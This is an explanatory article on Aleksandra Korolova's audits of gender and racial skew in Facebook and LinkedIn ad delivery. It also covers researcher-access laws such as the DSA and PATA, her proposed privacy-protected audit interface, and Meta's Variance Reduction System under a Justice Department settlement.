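# Aleksandra Korolova on independent researchers' access to platforms and their algorithms

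## Auditing platforms from outside, 2010 to 2021

Aleksandra Korolova is a computer scientist at Princeton University who audits the algorithms that online platforms use to decide who sees which advertisement. In these audits, a researcher gives an algorithm inputs that differ in one respect and compares the results. The companies own the algorithms and the data, so what researchers can test depends on their access. Until 2021, Korolova and her co-authors worked mainly with the access that any paying advertiser has. They learned a good deal this way but came to think the method was nearing its limits. She now argues that vetted researchers need a legal right, and a technical means, to test the algorithms directly.

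Korolova earned a bachelor's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and, in 2012, a doctorate from Stanford. Before joining Princeton in 2022, she was a research scientist at Google, a privacy adviser at Snap and an assistant professor at the University of Southern California, according to her Princeton faculty page, *Aleksandra Korolova*. Since February 2026 she has also sat on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. She writes on her website that today's most consequential algorithmic systems "are also the least inspectable".

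Korolova's first work on advertising concerned privacy, and in 2011 she published a case study of privacy violations through narrowly targeted ads. In a 2018 post quoted by 9to5Mac, she noted that Facebook let advertisers target people living in an area as small as a single house. She had therefore studied these privacy risks herself before platforms cited them as a reason to refuse researchers access.

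### How an auditor tests ad delivery

An advertiser on Facebook or LinkedIn writes an ad, sets a budget and an objective (such as clicks or the largest possible number of viewers), and specifies who may see the ad. This last step is called ad targeting. In ad delivery, the platform uses an algorithm to choose who within the targeted audience actually sees the ad. Each time a member of that audience opens the site, the platform holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest bid does not always win. According to Facebook's documentation, quoted in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), the winner is the ad with the highest "total value", which combines the bid, the estimated rate at which people will act on the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance.

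Such predictions come from a relevance estimator, an algorithm that scores how relevant a piece of content is to a given user and so shapes what that user sees. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, call relevance estimators the "brains" of social media, because platforms use them to rank ordinary posts as well as ads. Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn feed thousands of factors into theirs and disclose only some of them. An employer can therefore ask for an audience with equal numbers of men and women and still reach mostly men. Korolova and her co-authors call such an imbalance skew. The employer and the women who did not see the ad may never learn of it.

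In an external audit, one that uses only what an ordinary user or advertiser can see, the researcher cannot open the estimator and so buys ads instead. The auditor registers as an advertiser and uploads a list of people to serve as the audience. Two ads then run at the same time, with the same audience, budget and objective, so that only their content differs. More men than women may happen to be online that day, or rival advertisers may be bidding more for women than for men. These are confounders, factors other than the algorithm that could also explain a skewed result, and they bear on both ads alike. Afterwards the auditor takes from the platform's report the share of women among the viewers of each ad, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and asks whether the gap between them is larger than chance would produce:

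$$Z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{s(1-s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here *s* is the share of women among the viewers of both ads combined, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the number of viewers of each ad. A *Z* above 1.96 in absolute value is significant at the 95% level. The test concerns only the difference between the two audiences, so neither has to be half female.

### Facebook's housing and job ads, 2019

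Until then, public argument about discrimination in online advertising had centred on targeting. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". In March 2019, to settle several lawsuits, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or ZIP code. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued the company the same month, and Facebook replied that the department had no evidence that ad delivery contributed to discrimination.

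Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University led a study of Facebook ads. Their co-authors were Korolova, Alan Mislove of Northeastern, and Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of the research and advocacy group Upturn. The team spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which Facebook showed millions of times.

They first found that an ad's budget alone could skew its audience by gender. The same ad's audience was over 55% male on the lowest daily budgets and under 45% male on the highest. This fits an earlier hypothesis that women cost more to reach and that advertisers with small budgets therefore lose the auctions for them. The team then held budgets constant and varied the content. On average, the audience was over 75% male for a bodybuilding ad and over 90% female for a cosmetics ad. Most of the difference came from the picture.

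That left open whether viewers' clicks or Facebook's own predictions determined who saw the ads. To find out, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When the ads targeted all adult Facebook users in the United States, about 60% of those who saw the "masculine" squares were male, compared with about 45% for the "feminine" squares. Viewers could not have told the ads apart, so the most likely explanation is that Facebook classified the images automatically and used the result to choose who saw each ad.

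The job ads covered eleven occupations, each with five different pictures, and ran for 24 hours. Together, the lumberjack ads reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the janitor ads reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the team used North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race, to build an audience of white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another. They then estimated the racial makeup of the viewers from Facebook's report of where they were.

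The team ran each housing ad a second time with the markets swapped, in case people in Charlotte and Wilmington had different tastes in property. The audience was an estimated 27% white for luxury rental ads and 49% white for ads for cheap houses to buy. A generic ad that linked to Google's home page also went mostly to Black users, which shows why the team compared ads with one another rather than with an even racial split.

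The job ads competed for the same people at the same time, so competition from other advertisers cannot explain why the lumberjack and janitor ads reached different audiences. The researchers could therefore attribute the difference to how Facebook's system handled the ads' content. They could not say which feature of an ad mattered, or how Facebook delivers job ads in general. They also did not treat skew as wrong in itself, since a cosmetics ad that reaches mostly women is unlikely to break any law. For policy, they concluded that restrictions on targeting do not restrict delivery, and that if advertisers respond by choosing broader audiences, the platform's algorithm has more people to choose among.

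### Controlling for qualifications, 2021

The job results were legally weak because US employment law allows an advertiser to prefer people with the qualifications a job requires. Facebook could have argued that its algorithm had merely found the people most suited to felling trees. Korolova took up the problem at the University of Southern California with her doctoral student Basileal Imana and her colleague John Heidemann. Their 2021 paper, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired jobs that call for similar qualifications at employers whose workforces differ by gender. An algorithm based only on qualifications should deliver both ads in a pair to about the same mix of men and women, while one that had learned from existing patterns of employment would reproduce them.

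They chose three pairs:

| Job | Employer with relatively more men | Employer with relatively more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers male) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers female) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff female) | Netflix (35% of technical staff female) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women hold 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (women hold 62% of such jobs in jewellery stores) |

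In February 2021 the team ran each pair of ads on both Facebook and LinkedIn, three times per platform with different audiences, at $50 an ad. Every ad linked to a real vacancy. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender as Facebook does, so the team reused the voter-file method, with audiences made up of men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half.

All nine Facebook trials showed significant skew in the direction of the existing workforce, while only one of the nine LinkedIn trials showed significant skew at all. In one LinkedIn trial, among viewers whose gender the team could infer, women made up 233 of the 474 who saw the Domino's ad (49%) and 232 of the 426 who saw the Instacart ad (54%). That difference gives a *Z* of about 1.6, short of the threshold for significance, compared with 11 or more for the sales jobs on Facebook. The one significant LinkedIn result,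 for sales associates, only just passed the threshold, and the team's account of its direction is inconsistent. They call it the opposite of what they expected, yet describe more women seeing the jeweller's ad, which is what they had predicted. LinkedIn's samples were also small, so its results are better read as a lack of clear evidence of skew than as proof that there was none.

Imana and colleagues had run the Facebook ads with the "conversions" objective, which seeks viewers likely to act on the ad, so Facebook might have replied that it was only following the advertiser's request. They therefore repeated the Facebook trials with the "reach" objective, which seeks as many viewers as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine trials still showed significant skew. They concluded that the platform was responsible for the remaining skew.

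They could now rule out competition, the advertiser's choices and, to the extent that the paired jobs are alike, qualifications. Sapiezynski, who took no part in the second audit, conceded that someone might argue that selling cars and selling jewellery require different skills, but thought the difference between delivering pizza and delivering groceries negligible. The researchers still could not see why the algorithm behaved as it did. They also could not apply the usual test of equal opportunity, whether equally qualified men and women see an ad at equal rates, because they had no access to users' profiles. In 2021 they wrote that Facebook's algorithms "may be responsible for unlawful discriminatory outcomes". In their next paper, a year later, they described the same audit as having established that the algorithms were discriminatory. The experiment could not establish that in the legal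 sense, since no court had ruled on whether the employment statute covers ad delivery.

Facebook's spokesman answered that its system uses many signals to show people ads that will interest them. A LinkedIn vice president told Reuters (2021) that the findings matched the company's internal review. In DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads*, Korolova objected to Facebook's premise, saying that the user has expressed no interest and that "Facebook has decided on behalf of the user". She also said she had seen no noticeable change in ad delivery since the first audit. "We brought this to their attention two years ago," she said in MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), adding that she had offered to work with the company and had heard nothing back.

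### Limits of the external audit

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann wrote in 2022 that external methods were "reaching hard limits", and they described how long it had taken to deal with confounders alone. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names given mainly to Black babies were more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record, but she could not separate the effect of Google's algorithm from the behaviour of advertisers and users. The first Facebook audit did so six years later, and the second accounted for qualifications two years after that. Twitter's own researchers faced the same difficulty. They found that the platform's timeline amplified the political right more than the left, but they had measured what users saw, and confounders kept them from identifying the cause. Imana and colleagues therefore proposed letting auditors query the relevance estimator itself.

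Proxies for race and gender introduce their own errors. LinkedIn hides a county from its report when two or fewer people there saw an ad, so the team could not infer the gender of 31% to 44% of viewers in the trials for which they published a breakdown, and had to assume that these viewers resembled the rest. In the 2019 audit, about a tenth of deliveries fell outside the chosen markets, and at Facebook's request the researchers relabelled their charts to say that the racial shares were estimates. Korolova and her co-authors acknowledge that using voter files also raises an ethical problem, because the people listed in them become subjects of an experiment without knowing it.

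Each solution also tends to fit a single question. The paired-employer design works only where an auditor can find out how many men and women a company employs, so it does not carry over directly to housing ads or to race. Browser extensions that let volunteers record what they see work on desktop computers, but 98.3% of Facebook's users reach it through a phone app. Auditors also have to pay again each time they repeat an audit. The 2021 audit required nearly $5,000 in ads and several months of preparation. An earlier study of political advertising, which Korolova published with Rieke, Ali and colleagues in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, cost up to $13,000.

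In 2021, Korolova, Imana and Heidemann asked platforms to publish more delivery statistics and to protect them with differential privacy, which adds random noise to guarantee mathematically that a published result reveals very little about any one person. They considered this safer than the improvised rules in use. LinkedIn, for instance, withheld the size of any audience under 300, but they had got round the rule by submitting overlapping queries and subtracting one answer from another. They were wary of special access for auditors, because an advertiser could pose as an auditor to gain an advantage over competitors. They doubted that platforms had any incentive to make even these modest changes, and wrote that the changes "may need to be mandated by law".

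Platforms can also obstruct audits. Korolova and her co-authors list blocked accounts, changes to technical interfaces that broke auditing tools, and legal threats against researchers who scrape (collect data from web pages automatically). Her own audits were less exposed to these risks than other researchers' were, because she and her colleagues paid for their ads and stayed within the terms of service.

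### Facebook's disputes with New York University and Princeton, 2021

Laura Edelson, a doctoral candidate at New York University, led a project on political advertising that relied on a browser extension called Ad Observer. The extension, installed by about 16,000 volunteers, copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. On a website called the Ad Observatory, Edelson's team combined these records with Facebook's public library of political ads. Facebook objected in the summer of 2020, sent a formal demand that October, and on 3 August 2021 disabled the researchers' accounts.

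The company defended itself on privacy grounds. Clark (2021), a product director at Facebook, wrote in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* that the extension evaded the company's detection systems, gathered usernames and links to profiles, and collected data about people who had never installed it. He added that Facebook had offered the team a fuller set of election data through its research platform, Facebook Open Research and Transparency (FORT), and that the team had declined it.

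Edelson replied, in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021), that as far as she knew the "private" data were the names and pages of advertisers, which are public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and reported that it did not collect personal posts or information about friends, according to Platformer's *Facebook scrapes some researchers*. Edelson also pointed out that Facebook had left the extension running. A concern about what the extension collected does not easily explain why the researchers instead lost access to the ad library, the source of most of the Observatory's data.

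Clark had also written that Facebook acted in line with its privacy programme under an order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The order stemmed from a $5 billion settlement in 2019, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of some 87 million users. Two days after Clark's statement, Levine (2021), the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree* that the order "does not bar Facebook from creating exceptions for good-faith research", and noted that the company had already conceded the point. Levine thus rejected the claim that the law had required Facebook to act, but he declined to judge the dispute itself and left open whether the extension had harmed anyone's privacy.

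A Princeton team had meanwhile tried the route that Clark recommended. Korolova had not yet joined the university and was not on the team. Papakyriakopoulos, Gorham and colleagues recount in *Facebook's Illusory Promise of Transparency* that they applied for the FORT election data in March 2021 and received a contract that Facebook called "strictly non-negotiable" and attributed to the FTC. When they objected, the company admitted by email that it was under no such legal mandate.

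The clause that most troubled the Princeton researchers gave Facebook the right to review drafts and identify "Confidential Information" for removal. According to Digiday's *Princeton researchers ditch Facebook political ad project*, the contract's definition of that term included information about Facebook's products, technology and data processing, which could have covered the findings the team was after. The researchers asked whether it would, got no answer, and gave up the project. Facebook told Digiday that hundreds of researchers at more than 100 universities had signed the agreement and that it had so far rejected no paper under the review. That may be accurate, but it offered little security to a team that would have had to work for months before learning how Facebook interpreted the clause.

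Even if the terms had been acceptable, the data would not have supported the kind of audit Korolova runs. Meta (2021), formerly Facebook, described the package as targeting information for more than 1.65 million political and social-issue ads from the three months before the 2020 election. Because those ads had already run, researchers could use the data to study advertisers' targeting choices, but not to target two ads at the same audience and compare who the algorithm showed them to.

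## A proposal for audits with the platform's help, 2022 to 2023

By 2022, lawmakers in Brussels and Washington were drafting laws that would stop platforms from deciding for themselves which researchers get access. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann wrote their 2022 proposal in response to two of them: the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), a bill in the US Senate. These laws would require platforms to give vetted outside researchers privileged access, and the three called an audit done this way a platform-supported audit. Korolova (2022) presented the idea that summer in *Platform-supported Auditing Of Social Media Algorithms For Public Interest*, a talk for the Simons Institute at Berkeley. She pointed out that nobody had yet offered a concrete technical proposal for such audits.

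### Two laws without a mechanism

Before the DSA, the largest platforms had no legal duty to share anything they wished to withhold and could invoke fundamental rights as private companies, according to *The legal significance of independent research based on Article 40 DSA* (2024). The DSA entered into force on 16 November 2022, but the detailed procedure came only with the European Commission's delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2025).

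Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Paragraph 4, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires these companies to give vetted researchers access to data on a reasoned request from the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the company is established. The research must concern the systemic risks that large platforms pose in the EU or the measures they take against them. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The coordinators assess the applications, as the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* explains, so the platform does not choose who studies it. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, much of this work falls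 to the Irish regulator because most of the largest platforms are in Ireland. The institute reads paragraph 4 as covering non-public material such as users' recommendation histories and companies' internal documents.

PATA began as a discussion draft in December 2021, and Senator Chris Coons and three colleagues introduced it as a bill a year later. Imana and colleagues give its threshold as 25 million monthly users, the figure in the draft. The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022) raised this to 50 million in the United States. The National Science Foundation would have judged a project's scientific merit and decided which data it needed, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have set the safeguards, which could include encryption, logs of every keystroke and the removal of identifying details. Only researchers at American universities and nonprofits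 could take part, and private messages, biometric data and precise locations were excluded. A platform could appeal if it could not supply the data, if access would seriously endanger security or privacy, or if the safeguards were too weak. The FTC would also have checked findings for personal information and trade secrets before publication, a review that Facebook had reserved for itself in the contract the Princeton team refused.

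The U.S. Senate bill would also have protected researchers from lawsuits over data that users donate through browser extensions such as Ad Observer. Platforms would have had to report at least twice a year on the inputs, predictions and objectives of their ranking algorithms, without disclosing trade secrets. Congress did not pass the bill, and senators reintroduced it in June 2023, as Perrino (2023) reported in *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*.

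Imana and colleagues thought both laws promising but complained that neither specified how an audit would work without exposing users, through their profiles, or the company, through its algorithm. Under the DSA, platforms must explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms only to regulators, while researchers get access to "data". Edward Lempinen of UC Berkeley, writing before the DSA became law, took this to include data on how accurately recommendation algorithms work. But a relevance score for an ad that has never run does not exist until the platform calculates it, and Article 40(4) does not expressly entitle researchers to have it calculated.

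### Querying the relevance estimator

The proposal would let auditors query the relevance estimator through an interface closed to ordinary users and advertisers. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether LinkedIn's algorithm favours men when it delivers ads for jobs in science and engineering. The audit would have four steps:

1. The auditor uploads a job ad and two lists of users, one of men and one of women, whose gender the auditor already knows.
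2. The platform runs its estimator on the ad and each listed user, which produces a score for each person. It holds constant anything that depends on the moment, such as the time of day or how long someone has been logged in.
3. The platform counts how many men and how many women received each score, adds random noise to every count and returns the noisy counts.
4. The auditor compares the two sets of counts using a measure of fairness suited to the question.

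No ad runs and nobody bids, which removes the main confounders of external audits. The same interface would also work for a political post or a news story, and for race, age or party instead of gender. Platforms already let advertisers upload customer lists, and the authors suggest adapting that feature. Auditors would upload usernames because names and email addresses match only some accounts, a source of error in the 2021 audit.

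Auditors would not see the source code, the training data or the model's weights (the numerical values it learns in training). Companies guard these as business assets, and an auditor can detect unequal scores without them. In 2020 outside researchers did examine the code and data of Pymetrics, a start-up that screens job candidates, but the company had agreed to cooperate. With the more limited access proposed here, auditors could show that an estimator scores two groups differently but might not find out why.

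The authors were also no longer wary of special access, as they had been in 2021. They now relied on the vetting in the DSA and PATA to keep out advertisers posing as auditors.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Relevance scores can reveal private facts. If an estimator rates content about disability insurance as highly relevant to someone, that person may be disabled or caring for someone who is. The noise in the third step prevents the auditor from drawing such conclusions with any confidence.

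Imana and colleagues use the standard definition of differential privacy. Take any two datasets, *D*₁ and *D*₂, that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]$$

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's presence can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. The platform achieves this by adding noise to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. At ε = 0.1, the noise raises or lowers each count by 10 on average.

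For job ads, the authors measure fairness by equality of opportunity, the test they had been unable to apply in 2021. Qualified people in every group should have the same chance of receiving each score. If *P*ₐ,ᵧ is the share of qualified people in group *a* who receive score *y*, the auditor looks for the largest gap between any two groups at any score and checks that it is within a tolerance α:

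$$\max_{a_1,a_2,y}\left|P_{a_1,y}-P_{a_2,y}\right| \le \alpha$$

Noise makes these shares less accurate, so the auditor needs more people. The minimum number of qualified people in each group is

$$n_{\text{without noise}} = \frac{2}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{2|A||Y|}{\delta} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{with noise}} = \frac{8}{\alpha^2}\ln\frac{3|A||Y|}{\delta}$$

where |*A*| is the number of groups, |*Y*| the number of possible scores and δ the accepted probability of error.

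Most of the increase comes from splitting the margin of error. If each group's measured share is within α/2 of the truth, two groups with identical measurements cannot really differ by more than α. Without noise, sampling error can take up this whole margin. With noise, the authors allot half of it to sampling and half to the noise. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. The noise is also one more way for the measurement to go wrong, which turns the 2 inside the logarithm into a 3. Dividing one sample size by the other gives

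$$4\cdot\frac{\ln 3+\ln(|A||Y|/\delta)}{\ln 2+\ln(|A||Y|/\delta)}$$

This factor is largest when |*A*||*Y*|/δ equals 1, where it is 4 ln 3 / ln 2, or about 6.34. No real audit would reach that value, because it requires one group, one possible score and no confidence in the result. With realistic settings, the shared logarithm outweighs ln 2 and ln 3, and the factor stays close to 4. The result holds whenever ε is greater than α/2.

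In the authors' example, with two groups, 100 possible scores, a tolerance of 0.2 and 95% confidence, noise raises the minimum from 450 qualified people per group to 1,879. An audit that needed 1,000 people without noise would need about 4,000 with it, and at most 6,340.

Protecting privacy requires only a modest increase in sample size, but the fairness test in that example is weak. Suppose an estimator spread all the qualified men evenly over scores 51 to 100 and all the qualified women evenly over scores 1 to 50. Every man would outrank every woman, but the estimator would pass because the gap at any single score would be only two percentage points, far below the permitted 20. An auditor could catch this by grouping scores into a few broad bands, or by comparing the share of each group above a given score, a variant the paper describes. Cutting the tolerance α to 0.05 would multiply the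 required sample size by 16 with or without privacy noise, so the audit with noise would need about 30,000 qualified people in each group.

### Whether the platform answers honestly

The design depends on the platform running the same estimator it uses in production and reporting the scores accurately. Imana and colleagues concede that this is "a strong assumption" and defend it on four grounds. A platform that cheated would face serious legal consequences, as Volkswagen did over its emissions. Platforms also want to avoid embarrassing errors. Formal auditing discourages most abuse in corporate accounting, though some fraud persists. And platforms seemed to be growing more willing to support audits, not least because Facebook's June 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department required an outside body to verify changes to its ad delivery.

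The Volkswagen case supports the sceptics as well. The company's software recognised laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them, and the deception became known after outside researchers measured exhaust on the road. A platform would find an audit even easier to recognise, because the request would arrive through a dedicated interface with a list of the users involved. It could score that request with a corrected model and keep delivering ads with another. The authors answer that platforms can also recognise external audits, from the published methods, the North Carolina voter lists and the auditors' ad accounts. They can, but to deceive an external auditor a platform must change how it delivers real ads, which is harder than sending back false scores. External audits would therefore still be a useful check on the privileged ones. The paper leaves technical methods for detecting errors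 or deliberate non-compliance to future work.

Of the four grounds, the platforms' growing willingness has held up worst. Imana and colleagues noted at the time that Facebook's FORT programme and the research programme YouTube launched in July 2022 offered public material such as posts and videos, but no way to study how algorithms distribute it. Platforms have since increasingly restricted access to their data, partly to stop rival AI companies from training on it, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025).

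### Scores, volunteers and repeated audits

Even if the platform reports its scores truthfully, they do not alone determine who sees an ad, because bids and budgets also affect delivery. An estimator could score men and women alike while the ad still reached mostly men. A small difference in scores could also decide many close auctions. Because the test is so narrow, an auditor can attribute a disparity to the estimator with some confidence, but would need delivery data to learn how many women saw the job ad.

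The demographic data would come from volunteers or from the platform. Unlike the people in voter files, volunteers can consent and can report their qualifications, which public records rarely include. As evidence that enough people would enrol, the authors cite The Markup's Citizen Browser and Mozilla's Rally, whose participants agreed to share their browsing data. However, volunteers may not resemble other users, and the sample-size formula assumes a random sample from each group. The formula also counts only qualified people, so if one volunteer in ten were qualified for the advertised job, the authors' example would require nearly 38,000 recruits. A platform could instead supply a random sample of users who have disclosed their gender or race. This would avoid the need to recruit volunteers but give the audited company a say in who takes part.

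The authors consider it an advantage that platforms would not have to collect sensitive attributes themselves. But the auditor uploads a separate list for each group, and a platform might well work out which group each list represents. Differential privacy protects volunteers from the auditor but not from the platform, and the authors treat risks from the platform as outside the paper's scope.

Repeated audits weaken the privacy guarantee, because the ε of each query on the same people adds to the total. Suppose the total for a group of volunteers may not exceed 1. With a tolerance of 0.2, each query needs an ε above 0.1, so the auditor could test nine ads but not ten. After that the auditor would have to find new volunteers, accept weaker privacy or work with larger samples. Imana and colleagues do not settle how to divide the total or how often to renew it, which makes it harder to use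 the design to repeat a test each time a platform updates its algorithm.

### Privacy, trade secrets and Social Science One

Platforms had two main objections to opening their systems. Facebook argued that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limited what it could give researchers. Companies also wanted to keep their algorithms secret, a concern that the authors found "quickly comes up" in their discussions with platforms. Differential privacy addresses the privacy objection much better than the secrecy one. It hides what the estimator has inferred about any one person, but an audit is meant to reveal how the estimator treats whole groups, which a competitor might also find useful. Trade secrets are protected by keeping the code, data and weights from the auditor and by vetting whoever sends the queries.

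Some critics doubted that researchers needed a legal mandate. The R Street Institute's *Imperfect Legislative Solutions for Researcher Access to Social Media Data* points to Meta's voluntary cooperation with studies of the 2020 US election, which produced four papers in *Science* and *Nature*. Those papers show that a willing company can support serious research, but voluntary cooperation offers little to researchers whose questions a company would rather not have answered.

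Facebook had already shared data protected by differential privacy through Social Science One, a partnership with academics. In February 2020 Gary King and Nathaniel Persily announced that researchers could use its dataset of web addresses shared on Facebook. Facebook had cited the GDPR and agreed to release the data only with noise added. The project showed that a large platform could apply differential privacy to research data. But Facebook had made errors in data it supplied, which undermined the studies built on them. Imana and colleagues expect the embarrassment to make platforms careful in future. The errors are at least as good a reason to want an independent check, since a guarantee about the noise doesn't ensure that the underlying data were right.

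Persily came to favour compulsion. He told the Senate in October 2021 that Facebook and the other platforms had "lost their right to secrecy" and called for a national transparency law (Persily, 2021). That month he also published a proposal for one, with almost the same name as PATA.

No one has yet tested Korolova's design in practice, as Social Science One did with noisy data. On a December 2022 poster, Imana and colleagues listed building it with an ad platform as their next step, and the April 2023 version of the paper still described full implementation as future work. No platform appears to have adopted it since. Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, describe a growing gap between the access the DSA requires and the access platforms provide.

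## Audits without platform cooperation in the United States, 2022 to 2026

In the summer that Korolova presented her proposal, the US Justice Department sued Meta over the delivery of housing ads and settled within days. Meta agreed to change its algorithm and to let an outside firm check the results. Korolova's team had no part in that arrangement, so they tested the new system by buying ads, as they had with the old one.

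### The Justice Department's case against Meta

The Justice Department called the lawsuit its first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Its *Complaint* (2022) objected to three practices. Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, sex and other protected characteristics. It had offered a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, partly on the basis of sex. And its delivery algorithms used protected characteristics to predict who would respond to an ad. Facebook's 2019 settlement with civil rights groups had addressed the first two practices but not the third.

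Korolova writes on her website that her group's audits "have shaped litigation, regulation, and platform practice". Documents from the Department of Housing and Urban Development show that the audits did not start this case. A department official filed the original complaint in August 2018, the year before the first Facebook audit appeared, and the complaint already covered delivery as well as targeting.

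The audits may still have supplied evidence. The government lawyers cited unnamed researchers who had found that housing ads picturing a Black family were less likely to reach white users than otherwise identical ads picturing a white family. They also cited a December 2019 paper on the customer-matching tool, probably an audit by Sapiezynski and others that did not involve Korolova.

For ad delivery, the department relied heavily on its own tests, which resembled the academic audits. It placed more than 150 ads for randomly selected homes in two adjacent New York towns, one more than 60% Black and the other more than 90% white. The audience contained equal numbers of Black and white users, similar in income, age and sex. Facebook delivered the ads over 80,000 times, disproportionately showing ads for the mostly white town to white users and ads for the mostly Black town to Black users. The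 department called the steering substantial but gave no figures.

Meta denied wrongdoing. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum and about half a minute of its 2021 advertising revenue. It also agreed to stop using the customer-matching tool for housing ads and to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would reduce skew by gender and estimated race. The settlement was to lapse at the end of 2022 unless the two sides agreed on how large the reduction should be. They announced an agreement in January 2023, which extended the settlement until June 2026.

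### How the VRS works

The system compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it. The second group, the eligible audience, consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. For each demographic group *g*, Meta calculates two shares. The eligible ratio *E* is the group's share of all the ad impressions (single showings of an ad) that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, from any advertiser. The delivery ratio *D* is the group's share of the impressions of the housing ad itself. The "variance" of the ad is then

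$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|E_g - D_g\right|$$

Variance here is roughly the fraction of impressions that Meta would have to move from one group to another to make the distribution of impressions match the eligible ratios, which differs from variance in statistics. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, and 60% of the ad's impressions go to women, the variance is 10%.

The baseline gives more weight to people who see more ads. If women make up half of an audience but receive 60% of its ads, the system aims to give them 60% of the housing ad's impressions too. Mitra Ebadolahi of Upturn objects to this kind of baseline in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), arguing that a fairness target should not depend on past ad delivery. Korolova and Imana gave feedback on the explainer, which is written for lawyers and enforcement agencies.

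Users report their gender, but Meta has to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Meta assigns a person to a racial group if the estimated probability exceeds 50%, and adds noise to the totals for differential privacy.

Once an ad is running, the VRS periodically measures its variance and adjusts the advertiser's bid, which is one component of the total value that decides each auction. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the VRS multiplies the bid by a factor that makes the ad more or less likely to win. A machine-learning model uses the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer to determine whether to raise or lower the bid. The model does not receive the viewer's race or gender. Advertisers on Meta usually set a budget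 and leave the bidding to the platform, and they do not see the multiplier or its effect on what they pay.

### Guidehouse's reviews

The settlement required an independent reviewer to check Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse and paid its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. The test was coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stayed within 10% or 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) give these results for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

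| Variance | Target, early 2023 | Achieved, January–April 2023 | Target, mid-2024 | Achieved, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, within 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, within 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, within 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, within 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's figures matched the company's exactly. The match provides limited assurance because Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to Meta's own totals for each ad. It did not have the underlying records, and it ran no ads of its own. Imana and colleagues conclude that it could do little to check whether the impressions or their demographic breakdown were accurate. The settlement let the reviewer request any further information it needed to verify compliance, and take a dispute as far as the court.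 But Guidehouse had no reason to ask about costs or the number of people reached, since the targets covered neither.

Guidehouse tested Meta's calculations on synthetic data and found that the privacy noise affected the results considerably. The share of synthetic ads with a variance within 5% was 54.2% without noise and averaged 32.9% with it. For one ad, 30 runs on identical data produced variances from 2.9% to 26.3%. On average the noise made Meta's results look worse, so it does not suggest that the company was trying to make its figures look better. But Imana and colleagues point out that the noise makes the results hard for an outsider to dispute, because Meta can attribute a discrepancy to it.

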